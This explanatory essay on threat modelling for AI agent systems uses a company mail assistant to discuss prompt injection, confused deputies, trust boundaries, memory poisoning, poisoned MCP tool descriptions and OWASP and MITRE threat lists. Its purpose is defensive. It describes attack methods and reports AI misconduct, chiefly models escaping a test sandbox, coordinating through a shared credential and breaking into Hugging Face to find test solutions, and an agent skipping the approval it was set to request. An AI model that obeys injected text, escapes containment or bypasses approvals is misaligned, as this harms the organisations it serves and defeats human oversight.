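# Threat enumeration for AI agent systems made of many components

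## AI agent systems and the questions of threat modelling

An AI agent system is a language model together with the data sources, memory, tools, other agents and host machines through which it acts. While a chatbot on its own only returns text, an agent system can also read a mailbox, search files, run code or make a payment, often taking several of these actions in a row without asking anybody. Threat modelling is the practice of working out from a system's description how someone could misuse or damage it, ideally before anyone builds it. Threat enumeration is the step that lists what can go wrong. This step is hard for agent systems because many attacks on them don't break any single component, meaning a part that somebody can name and review by itself. For example, an incoming message can cause a system to send company files to an outsider even though every component works as designed.

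### One request through a mail assistant

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a software security nonprofit, lists planning, memory and tool use as the core capabilities of an agent. A company mail assistant has all three and is still small enough to understand as a whole. It has six components. Mail ingestion receives incoming mail and extracts the text. The document store keeps that text alongside the company's own files. The planner, which consists of the model and the code around it, turns a goal and its context into the next action, and the tool runner carries out that action. Memory keeps notes from one session to the next. The deployment host is the machine that runs all of this and holds the credentials, which are the passwords and access keys for the company's mail and calendar. Three parties are outside the system: an external sender, the user (an employee) and an external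 recipient.

Suppose a supplier writes that a shipment will arrive on Thursday. The mail reaches mail ingestion (F1), which files the text in the document store (F2). Later the user types a request to tell a customer in Lyon when the shipment is due (F4). The code around the model fetches the supplier's mail (F3) and a note from memory that this customer prefers French (F8), and combines them with the request into one text. The model responds with text that names the address lookup tool and fills in its inputs. The planner passes this call to the tool runner (F5), which takes the credentials it needs from the host (F9), looks up the customer's address and returns it (F6). The cycle then repeats with the address added to the text. This time the model calls the mail tool, which sends the customer a message in French (F10). Finally, the planner stores a note that the customer wants news of deliveries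 (F7), and that note will come back in a later session.

| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Outside sender | Mail ingestion | E-mails and attachments |
| F2 | Mail ingestion | Document store | Extracted text |
| F3 | Document store | Planner | Mails and files that bear on the request |
| F4 | User | Planner | The request |
| F5 | Planner | Tool runner | The name of a tool and its inputs |
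| F6 | Tool runner | Planner | The tool's result |
| F7 | Planner | Memory | Notes to keep |
| F8 | Memory | Planner | Notes from earlier sessions |
| F9 | Deployment host | Tool runner | Credentials |
| F10 | Tool runner | Outside recipient | Outgoing mail |

The components are functions and need not be separate programs. OWASP notes that most deployments build planning, memory and tool use into one piece of software. Real systems also tend to be bigger. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) diagrams a business system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports for them. It has 10 processes (three with language models), 7 data stores and 27 data flows.

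### Threats, vulnerabilities and attack paths

Security people use the word "threat" loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, drawn from official publications, has more than twenty definitions of *threat*, one of which describes a likelihood rather than an event. Some security circles use the word for the attacker, as Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes. The definitions in *The threats to our products*, a Microsoft paper by Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), are among the best for making lists. A threat is anything that could happen, through malice or otherwise, with an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is a characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. In the mail assistant, one threat is that a confidential contract reaches an outsider.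 A vulnerability behind it is that the tool runner will send mail to any address. An attack would be a particular e-mail that causes the assistant to send the contract to an outsider.

Most definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry refer to a weakness, which suggests a defect. That fits the mail assistant badly, because sending mail to any address is a feature the user wants. A less common definition in the same entry fits better. It describes a characteristic of design, location, security posture or operation, "or any combination thereof", that leaves a system open to disruption or exploitation. By this definition, a combination can be a vulnerability even if each part is a sensible design choice.

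NIST defines the *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out, though people disagree about what counts as a boundary in an agent system. Anyone who has the company's address can reach F1, and F10 carries data out. An attack path is a sequence of steps through connected components from the attacker's entry point to a harm, for example F1, F2, F3, F5, F10. Kohnfelder and Garg already knew of multi-step attacks, in which one minor break-in leads to the next, and they advised finding and improving the weakest link. The example path may involve no break-in at all, in which case it is hard to tell which link to improve.

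### Prompt injection

An outside sender can start the assistant down that path by prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction although the text's author had no authority to give one. The programmer Simon Willison recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

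*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the name "prompt injection" is misleading because it suggests a close likeness to SQL injection. Programmers can keep instructions and data apart in a database with parameterised queries, which make it impossible for the database to run a value as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so it has no separate channel for data. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later process. Developers can make the attack harder by training models to give priority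 to the real instructions or by marking outside text as data, but David C doubts that either will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

The mail assistant example closely resembles a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, which the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that one e-mail from outside could make Copilot fetch internal files and send their contents to an attacker's server, without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft issued emergency patches. Ordinary criminals have since adopted the idea. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing e-mails written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

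Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing message gets the assistant to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the judging checked both that the attack did the harm and that the assistant's reply hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now at least a year old, and the contestants had an easier task than a real attacker would, because they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. The newer benchmark *INFUSE* (2026)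 found a higher average success rate over a mix of older and recent models without added defences, at 19.6% of attack runs when judged by a language model and 15.4% by a rule-based check. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the competition counted every failed draft as an attempt.

Even the lowest of these rates should worry the owner of a mailbox, because email costs almost nothing to send and an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, two hundred of them would give the attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

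### The confused deputy

The damage from prompt injection depends on the authority the model has. Security engineers have a much older term for a program with more authority than the person steering it, the confused deputy. Hardy tells the "nearly true story" behind the name in *The Confused Deputy*. At the timesharing company Tymshare, users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. That directory also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

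Hardy could not find a faulty part. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which applied to which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user who has none for the billing file can't make the compiler write debugging output there.

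In the mail assistant, the tool runner acts with the host's credentials (F9), and the person steering it may be an outside sender. OWASP describes the agent version of the problem as an agent with higher privileges than its user. In the mail assistant, the problem can arise even when the agent and user have the same privileges, because the user may be allowed to read the contract and mail it anywhere, while the sender is allowed to do neither.

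Hardy's remedy only partly applies to language models. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote which file, so they could tie each write to one authority. A model gets the user's request and a stranger's mail as one text, and the resulting tool call has no record of which one prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and would limit what they can do, under a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Outside senders can't read company files or write in the company's name, so a mail assistant that has just read outside mail couldn't do so either, though that is most of what the user wanted it for.

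### The four questions

Threat modelling, in the definition of the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, means analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. The manifesto, by a group of fifteen practitioners, organises the work around four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
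4. Did we do a good enough job?

Threat enumeration answers the second of the four questions, what can go wrong. It depends on the first, because a team cannot list what might go wrong on a flow missing from its diagram. For the third, the team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. The security consultant Adam Shostack, who developed the questions, phrases the fourth as "Did we do a good job?" Shostack (2024) grants in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that "good enough" helps beginners, but finds it hard to tell what good enough would be. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues had already admitted in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, that there were no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model.

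Shostack also wants each team to model only what it is working on. He warns that practitioners who fear missing "compositional threats", which appear only in the whole system, take in ever larger views of it and end up with findings they can't act on. This is a fair warning about effort, but it is less reassuring when one team owns mail ingestion and another owns the tool runner, because neither then owns the path from F1 to F10. Shostack says that in an ideal world the teams would collaborate.

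### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

The usual answer to the first question is a data flow diagram, which shows a system as outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Hernan and colleagues draw outside parties as rectangles, processes as circles, data stores as pairs of parallel lines and flows as arrows. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, which separates the elements the modeller trusts from those the modeller doesn't. Mail ingestion, the planner and the tool runner are processes in the mail assistant, and the document store and memory are data stores. The deployment host fits the notation least well because the other components run on it. It is drawn as the store that the credentials come from.

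Hernan and colleagues offer some rules of thumb for checking a diagram. Data must not appear from nowhere or vanish, so every store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. The document store (F2 in, F3 out) and memory (F7 and F8) pass this check. The host fails because the ten flows leave out the administrator who put the credentials there. A full model would include that administrator and the reply that the user reads on the screen, which the flows also leave out.

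The standard aid for the second question is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg proposed it in 1999 for Microsoft's product teams, and their paper stayed inside the company for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. Each kind of threat violates one property that a secure system should have. The pairs below come from Hernan and colleagues, and the example for each is from the mail assistant.

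| Category | Property that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger forges the finance director's address on a mail (F1), and the planner treats the text as a colleague's |
| Tampering | Integrity | A mail leads the planner to store a false bank account for a supplier in memory (F7) |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The log shows only the assistant's own account, so a user can deny having ordered a message (F10) |
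| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The tool runner mails a confidential contract to an outsider (F10) |
| Denial of service | Availability | A mail sets off an endless round of tool calls (F5, F6) that uses up the budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An outside sender with no account gets the tool runner to act with the host's credentials (F9) |

The tampering example is what OWASP calls memory poisoning. It counts as tampering even though the attacker never touches the memory, because Kohnfelder and Garg included "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly" in that category.

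The STRIDE categories overlap, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* says that they are not a rigorous classification. A forged email that causes a contract to be sent out is spoofing at F1, elevation of privilege at F9 and information disclosure at F10. This repetition does no harm when the aim is to find threats, and Hernan and colleagues welcome a little redundancy. An analyst who wants to count threats, however, must first decide whether that email is one threat or three.

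## What counts as a boundary in an agent system

Shostack (2026), in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, proposes dropping "trust" from "trust boundary", the usual name for the dotted lines on a data flow diagram. Some of the people he taught got stuck on what trust meant, whereas most developers and operators already know what a boundary is. He adds that even without "trust", people use "boundary" for three things: a conceptual location, the policy they expect to hold there, and the technical system that enforces it.

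### Place, rule and mechanism

A team can easily have a place and a rule without a mechanism to enforce the rule. Suppose the builders of the mail assistant draw a line between the outside sender and mail ingestion (F1), and write next to it that the assistant may use outside mail as information but must never follow instructions in it. The text of each message still travels along F2 and F3 into the model's input, and no component applies the rule. A reviewer would see a boundary at F1 in the diagram, but nothing there would stop an attacker.

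A mechanism can also enforce a different rule from the one its owner chose. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents and set one of them, the Claude chatbot, to ask for approval before creating an e-mail draft, an action that does little harm by itself. Sometimes it created the draft without asking, and its log listed the action as needing no approval. They got this result on at least three occasions in June and July 2026. They think a language model was reviewing requests in the user's place without the user being told.

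A boundary is a place where data or authority passes between parts that the system's owner trusts differently, together with the rule that should hold there. The definition does not require a working mechanism to enforce the rule. If it did, the mail assistant would have no boundary at F1, and a reviewer could not report the missing mechanism.

"Trusts differently" needs a test, given the trouble Shostack's students had. The owner trusts two parts differently if it would let one do something it would forbid the other. The company lets employees, but not outside senders, read its contracts, so it trusts them differently. The test must apply to whoever wrote the data as well as to the program that passes it on. The document store belongs to the company, but F3 can carry a stranger's words out of it, so F3 crosses a boundary too.

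Other definitions are broader. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, defines a boundary as any interface across which assumptions about integrity, confidentiality or authorization may fail. It lists seven in a typical agent system, including one between the user and the agent, where even an honest employee's ambiguous request can lead to harm. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* lists five, each with a yes-or-no question to be answered at run time. The number matters little because it depends on how finely the system is divided.

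### Data and authority

Data crosses a boundary when text or a file passes over it, and authority crosses when one part becomes able to act with another's permission. F1 carries only data, while F9 carries authority because the credentials let the tool runner send mail as the company. The user's request (F4) carries both, since it describes a task and permits the assistant to do it.

Shostack's example of the Codecov incident shows why a component's authority and its outbound connections need separate rules. An uploader script in a software build pipeline could read the pipeline's secrets, which gave it authority it shouldn't have had. It could also connect to arbitrary hosts, which allowed data to leave the pipeline. Shostack thinks that forbidding outbound connections from a pipeline is fairly simple and that protecting the secrets may be harder.

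In most software, a team can treat data crossings and control crossings separately, because the software doesn't treat data as commands. Where it does, the usual remedy is to separate them. Telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new signalling system, which became standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

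As David C explained, a language model has no separate channel for commands. In the mail assistant, a stranger's message crosses F1 and F3 as data. If the model follows it as an instruction, the resulting tool call goes out with the company's credentials, which gives the stranger the use of authority the message never had.

Forbidding the text an agent reads from changing its task would remove much of the agent's usefulness. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that a user asks to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent reads the issue, sees that it depends on another one, and summarises both. The text of the first issue has changed the agent's task, and the user is glad of it. Likewise, if an employee asks the mail assistant to deal with a supplier's query, and the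 supplier has asked for an order number, the assistant is supposed to act on the supplier's request.

Christodorescu and colleagues say that whether such a change is an attack depends on who wrote the text that caused it and how far the change goes. They compare the situation to a web page that loads scripts from other sites. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from, and it can confine what the script does. With agents, it is hard to establish where an instruction came from, and confinement is either missing or works only some of the time.

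Security engineers normally distinguish data flow, the movement of information, from control flow, the order in which a program carries out instructions. In their review of 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions, Michael and Roesner combine the two into *task flow*, the flow of information and instructions while an agent works on a task. Twelve of the systems try to protect task flow in general, and three aim only to keep sensitive data from leaking.

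For threat enumeration, any boundary that text crosses on its way to the model therefore needs two rules, one for who may see the text and one for what the text may cause. Teams are likely to forget the second rule because the flow looks like a delivery of information on the diagram.

### Who counts as the adversary

The same diagram can have different boundaries depending on whom the team is worried about. The 21 systems differ a good deal on this, according to Michael and Roesner's counts. The last column applies each answer to the mail assistant.

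| Adversary | Systems | Where it puts a boundary in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, well-meaning but open to injection and error | 10 | Between the planner and the tool runner (F5) |
| Third-party tools | 6 | At the results that tools return (F6) |
| Outside data only | 2 | At incoming mail and its later retrieval (F1, F3) |
| The agent's provider | 1 | Between the company and whoever runs the model |
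| No threat model given | 6 | Impossible to tell |

The rows add up to more than 21 because three systems guard against more than one adversary. Some of the other systems explicitly trust the makers of third-party tools. If the mail assistant's owner also trusts them, F6 is no longer a boundary against the tool's maker, but a tool that fetches a web page will still return text written by strangers.

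The most common threat model is a fallible agent. It has the advantage of also covering outside data, the source of most of the agent's confusion, but it leaves out the provider. Only one system treats the provider as a possible adversary, although any agent that doesn't run locally sends its input to someone else's computers. Six systems state no threat model at all, which is a worse omission, because nobody can check whether a rule holds without knowing who might try to break it.

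### Four hard cases

The mail assistant's planner is hard to place on a diagram that gives each component one shape. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026) points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. The planner is a process because it turns text into tool calls, a store because the model's input keeps what the planner has read so far in the session, and an actor when it picks a recipient nobody named.

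The definition of a boundary avoids part of the problem because it applies to flows, whatever shapes they connect on the diagram. The difficult part is inside the planner, where the user's request and the stranger's mail meet without crossing any line on the diagram. A team can make this visible by drawing the model and the code around it separately. The diagram then shows one more flow, the model's response, where ordinary code could check a proposed action before passing it on. Chen and colleagues put a boundary in the same place, between planning and execution. This separation may be unnecessary for simpler agents. Bishop Fox considers one that only looks things up in an internal database for a user, and finds that a conventional program in its place would face nearly the same threats.

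Agent memory has a boundary between the session that writes a note and the later session that reads it, so Chen and colleagues call it a temporal boundary. Memory looks harmless on the diagram because the planner both writes the notes (F7) and reads them back (F8). But if the planner read a stranger's mail in the earlier session, its note may contain the stranger's instructions. The later session sees the note without the mail, so the note looks like the assistant's own.

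In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such notes steer an agent. They gave agents pairs of tools, one safe and one risky, and stored an instruction in memory that favoured the risky one. Then they cleared the conversation and set an ordinary task, so that only memory could explain a change in behaviour. With three models from 2025, the agents chose the risky tool in more than 90% of trials. Instructions to use tools in an unsafe order worked in 53% to 69% of trials. With no stored note, or a harmless one, the rate was zero. These figures apply once the note is in memory. An outside sender would first have to get the mail assistant to store it, a step the researchers measure separately.

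Xu and colleagues also don't count the stored note as an attack until a later session retrieves it and acts on it. That is sensible for measuring success, but a threat modeller should set rules for both writing and retrieving notes, because a bad note is easier to trace on the day the planner writes it. Of the twelve defences that Chen and colleagues compared, eleven check tool use and none protects memory integrity.

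Authority can also persist over time. Michael and Roesner found that new sessions of the desktop agent Claude Cowork start without earlier file permissions, but a reopened session keeps the ones it had. They found no way to revoke these permissions in the app itself.

Tool descriptions cross a boundary before any tool runs, because the planner reads them to learn what each tool does. The mail assistant's ten flows leave this out, since F6 covers only the results of tools that have already run. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services, which requires the user's consent before a tool runs. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) reports that this check comes too late, because when a program connects to an MCP server, the server's descriptions go straight into the model's input. In a test, one description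 contained an instruction to add a harmful command to everything the model ran. The programs that the firm tried would follow it even when using other tools, so the server's own tool never had to be called.

MCP has the rule and the mechanism that the definition calls for, but the mechanism guards tool calls, not the tool descriptions that carry the attack. The same flaw defeats the separation between servers. They are not directly connected, but the model reads what all of them send and can pass one server's instructions to another. Trail of Bits recommends reviewing descriptions before the model sees them and alerting the user when one changes.

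At the deployment host, whether there is a boundary depends on whose authority is passing. The tool runner uses the company's credentials (F9) whether the user or a stranger's email prompted the call. It is acting for whoever steered the planner, and the company would never give its credentials to an outside sender. By the test above, F9 therefore crosses a boundary whenever outside text has reached the model. A team might miss this boundary because both ends of F9 belong to the company.

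Chen and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for access that an agent inherits from the account it runs under, beyond what any one task requires. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 87 papers, describes a related problem. Systems typically check an agent's entitlement once and then fix its privileges, while the agent's trustworthiness changes with what it reads. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack that shows the result, in which a poisoned tool description redirected an agent working for an analyst. The tool was approved, the database query ran with the analyst's own permissions, and the data went to a server on the allowed list. Every action was legitimate, and Microsoft locates the vulnerability "in the trust boundary between them". Chen and colleagues would replace inherited access with explicit grants that are limited in scope and time and need fresh approval when the context changes.

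### Boundaries and the model's choices

Some practitioners doubt that anyone can draw an agent's boundaries in advance. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, hold that the boundaries are dynamic, defined by the model's behaviour at run time. After a single message, a model may decide to read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results elsewhere. Each action crosses a different boundary, and an attacker who can influence the model's input can influence which ones it crosses. *ATrust* (2026) describes a defence with a moving boundary. At first the boundary contains only the user's request, since the agent has not yet read anything from outside. A trained component then admits further pieces of information as the task goes on.

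A model can only choose among boundary crossings that somebody has made possible. The mail assistant can't make a payment, whatever instructions a mail contains, because it has no payment tool and no bank credentials. Leath and Huang's own results support this. Their scanner used static analysis, which reads the code without waiting for the model to choose anything, on a sample agent with five kinds of tool. It listed 24 assets, such as databases and secrets, with 169 data flows between them. David C relies on the same fact when he estimates the damage from prompt injection by asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the connected tools.

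Keeping Shostack's senses of the term apart removes much of the disagreement. The design fixes the places where data and authority can cross, but the right rule at each place often depends on the task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent needs permission to write in one comment box when a user asks it to comment on a GitLab issue, but needs no write permission when the user asks for a summary of the same issue. In the mail assistant, sending a price list to the customer in Lyon (F10) is correct if the user asked for it and a leak if the request came only from a stranger's mail. A team can therefore list the crossings before launch, but it also has to work out how the rule at each one will depend on the task.

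Listing the crossings helps less when the tools are very general, because a command line or a web browser can reach so much that the list rules out little. Browser agents often act through clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues think it makes no sense to write security policies at that level. They point to a system that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce, where the meaning of an action is easier to see. The list also goes out of date when somebody connects a new tool, and it can be wrong from the start if a component allows a crossing its owner doesn't know about.

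### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI had a list of that kind in July 2026. It was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. Shostack describes the case as partly a failure to consider how to make boundaries work.

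The most important boundary was between the test environment and the internet. OpenAI (2026) describes the environment as highly isolated, with network access limited to installing software packages through an internal service that fetched and stored copies of them. The boundary's place was the edge of the test network, and its rule was that packages could come in but the models could not go out. The mechanism enforcing that rule depended on the package service having no flaw that a model could use to get out, but the service had one that nobody had known about.

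A less obvious boundary lay between one test run and another. Each run had its own container, an isolated software environment, but according to OpenAI's later technical report, many runs shared a credential for the package service. Agents in separate runs used it to leave notes for one another on the service. At first they didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the service was built to accept the credential and store what they sent.

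On Hugging Face's side, the boundary that failed was between data and code. The company processes datasets that outsiders upload, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that ran as code on one of its machines. From there the intruder collected credentials and moved into other internal systems. This case involved ordinary software rather than a language model, but the pattern is the same as in the mail assistant example above. Input that arrived as data was treated as an instruction and carried out with the authority of the system that received it.

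By July 8, OpenAI had good reason to doubt that the package service could enforce the boundary on its own, though it would be unfair to blame the company simply for not knowing about a hidden flaw. According to the report, agents had already reached the internet through the same service in May, and an internal team had noticed disallowed internet access around that time. In early July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It took that installation offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted what agents could request, then resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again the next day. This history makes Shostack's judgement look right. OpenAI now warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses ...".

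## Why flat checklists miss threats between components

OpenAI's warning applies to a common way of looking for threats. A team goes through a published list and decides whether the system has protection against each threat. This makes the list a flat checklist, because the team considers each threat separately and has no model of how the components connect. Teams don't have to use lists this way, but it is the quickest way, and several good lists now exist for agent systems.

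### OWASP's threat list and decision path

Version 1.1 of OWASP's guide to agentic threats (December 2025) has 17 entries, numbered T1 to T17. They cover threats that agents introduce or change. Other OWASP lists cover general flaws in software and language models. Readers find the relevant entries by following a decision path of six yes-or-no questions, which are shortened here and answered for the mail assistant.

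| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent work out its own steps towards a goal? | T6 intent breaking and goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T8 repudiation and untraceability | Yes |
| 2. Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucination attacks | Yes |
| 3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside integrations? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected remote code execution and code attacks; T16 insecure inter-agent protocol abuse; T17 supply chain compromise | Yes |
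| 4. Does it rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? | T9 identity spoofing and impersonation | Yes |
| 5. Does it need people in order to reach its goals or work well? | T10 overwhelming the human in the loop; T15 human manipulation | Yes |
| 6. Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 agent communication poisoning; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems | No |

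In a cascading hallucination (T5), the model produces something false, and memory, tools or other agents repeat it until it passes for fact. An attacker overwhelms the human in the loop (T10) by triggering so many, or such complicated, approval requests that the person stops reading them properly. In protocol abuse (T16), an attacker exploits flaws in standards such as MCP, for example to bypass the user's consent.

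The path leaves the mail assistant with 14 of the 17 threats, and the leak of a confidential contract fits several of them. The stranger's e-mail changes the planner's goal (T6) and gets it to misuse the mail tool (T2). OWASP defines tool misuse as abuse within the agent's authorised permissions. The leak also resembles OWASP's first example of identity spoofing (T9), in which an injected prompt gets an agent to send mail in a user's name.

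Whether a threat gets its own entry is partly an editorial decision. Version 1.1 still says that supply chain problems need no new entry because another OWASP list covers them, but its table a few pages later lists them as T17.

### The Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS

On December 9, 2025, OWASP (2025) published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, as a starting point for reducing the most critical risks. OWASP's *Resources Library* had no newer edition at the start of December 2026. The examples below again use the mail assistant.

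| Code | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | A stranger's mail turns a request for a summary into an order to send out a contract |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The mail tool, working normally, sends the contract |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The message goes out with the company's credentials |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The maker of a tool changes it after the company has approved it |
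| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | None, unless somebody adds a tool that runs code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | A false bank account for a supplier stays in memory |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | None, because there is only one agent |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A wrong delivery date in memory goes into every later message |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | The user pays a false invoice because the assistant called it genuine |
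| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The planner pursues a goal that nobody gave it |

The first three examples are stages of one attack. A reviewer could go down the table, judge each row by itself and never notice.

OWASP also has a guide for people who build agents. The first version, *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025), supplemented the threat list with technical recommendations. The new version, *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), came out on November 10. According to OWASP's description, it covers secure architectures, mitigation, access controls, runtime protection, supply chains and testing, all of which help a team once it knows what it is defending against. The description mentions no new procedure for finding threats, so there is no sign that the guide replaces the threat list and decision path for that purpose.

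The third list is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), from MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. It dates from October 2020 and had reached version 2026.07 in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). It groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under the goals they serve, called tactics. One tactic is gaining some level of access to an AI model. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques for the November 2025 release, with further additions in February 2026.

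ATLAS gained fourteen agent techniques in October 2025. Zenity, the security company that worked on them with MITRE, describes one that closely fits the mail assistant. The attacker uses a prompt to make an agent call a tool that can write or send something, and the stolen data travels in the tool's inputs, so the theft looks like a legitimate action. The tool might send an e-mail, update a customer record or generate an image.

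MITRE's own work with ATLAS uses more than a flat checklist. When MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, the team matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and drew the flow of the attack. It used both to identify which techniques were choke points that attackers rely on. The list alone would not have been enough, because a choke point is a step shared by many attack paths, and a list doesn't show paths. MITRE (2026) has also begun to write code that stages attacks, such as prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Staged attacks test the system with its components connected, but they cover only scenarios that somebody has thought of.

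### The argument against flat checklists

The case against relying on a flat checklist has three premises and a conclusion.

1. With a flat checklist, a reviewer answers questions about each item or component separately.
2. Some harms depend on how the components connect.
3. A reviewer can give identical answers for every component of two systems that differ in safety.
4. Therefore the answers cannot settle whether a system is safe.

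The first premise follows from the definition of a flat checklist. The second is hard to deny. Text from a stranger is harmless in a store that nobody reads, as is a mail tool that only honest employees can control. But if a planner reads the store and can use the mail tool, the stranger can use that text to make the planner email a contract outside the company.

Under the third premise, a connection can be dangerous even when no component has a flaw, such as a missing permission check, that a careful reviewer would find. Somebody could accept all the preceding points and still doubt this. If every dangerous connection did leave a detectable flaw in some component, reviewing the components would be enough, even though the harm arises between them. But the premise is only that such a pair of systems is possible, so one example is enough to prove it.

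### Two versions of the mail assistant

Suppose the company splits the assistant's planner into two copies of the same software. The inbox planner reads outside mail and company files. The files planner reads only company files, which we assume contain nothing written by strangers. Both take requests from the user, and each has its own memory. A planner's output can go only to the tool runner, which looks up addresses in the company's own directory and sends mail, or to the user's screen. The screen shows plain text and loads nothing from outside, since loading outside content would give data another way out.

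In the open version, the inbox planner's output goes to the tool runner and the files planner's output goes to the screen. In the closed version, the company has swapped the two destinations. Both versions have the same components, the same settings and the same number of connections.

| Question for the reviewer | Open version | Closed version |
|---|---|---|
| Does mail ingestion accept mail from strangers? | Yes | Yes |
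| Does the document store give each planner only what it may read? | Yes | Yes |
| Can text in a planner's input steer that planner? | Yes | Yes |
| Does memory keep the two planners' notes apart? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the tool runner use only approved tools and log every call? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the host give credentials only to the tool runner? | Yes | Yes |
| **Can a stranger's mail by itself get a contract sent out?** | **Yes** | **No** |

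In both versions, a stranger's mail reaches a planner that can read the contract. In the open version, the planner can also call the mail tool, while in the closed version, the worst it can do is show the user something false or foolish. The user might believe it, so the closed version isn't safe in every respect. But only the closed version is safe against this leak, which proves the third premise.

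The leak in the open version is a cross-boundary threat, one that exists only because of how components connect and can't be found by reviewing any one component alone. Removing the leak makes more work for the user. To tell the customer in Lyon about the shipment, a user of the closed version has to read the supplier's date on the screen and type it into a request to the files planner.

Since the first six answers are the same for both versions, a reviewer who has only those answers must give both the same verdict. Passing both would miss the leak in the open version, while failing both, perhaps because text can steer a planner, would reject the closed version for a leak it can't have. Every model in the public competition described earlier gave in to some injected instructions, so a team that rejected every system with a steerable planner would have to reject nearly every agent that reads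 outside text.

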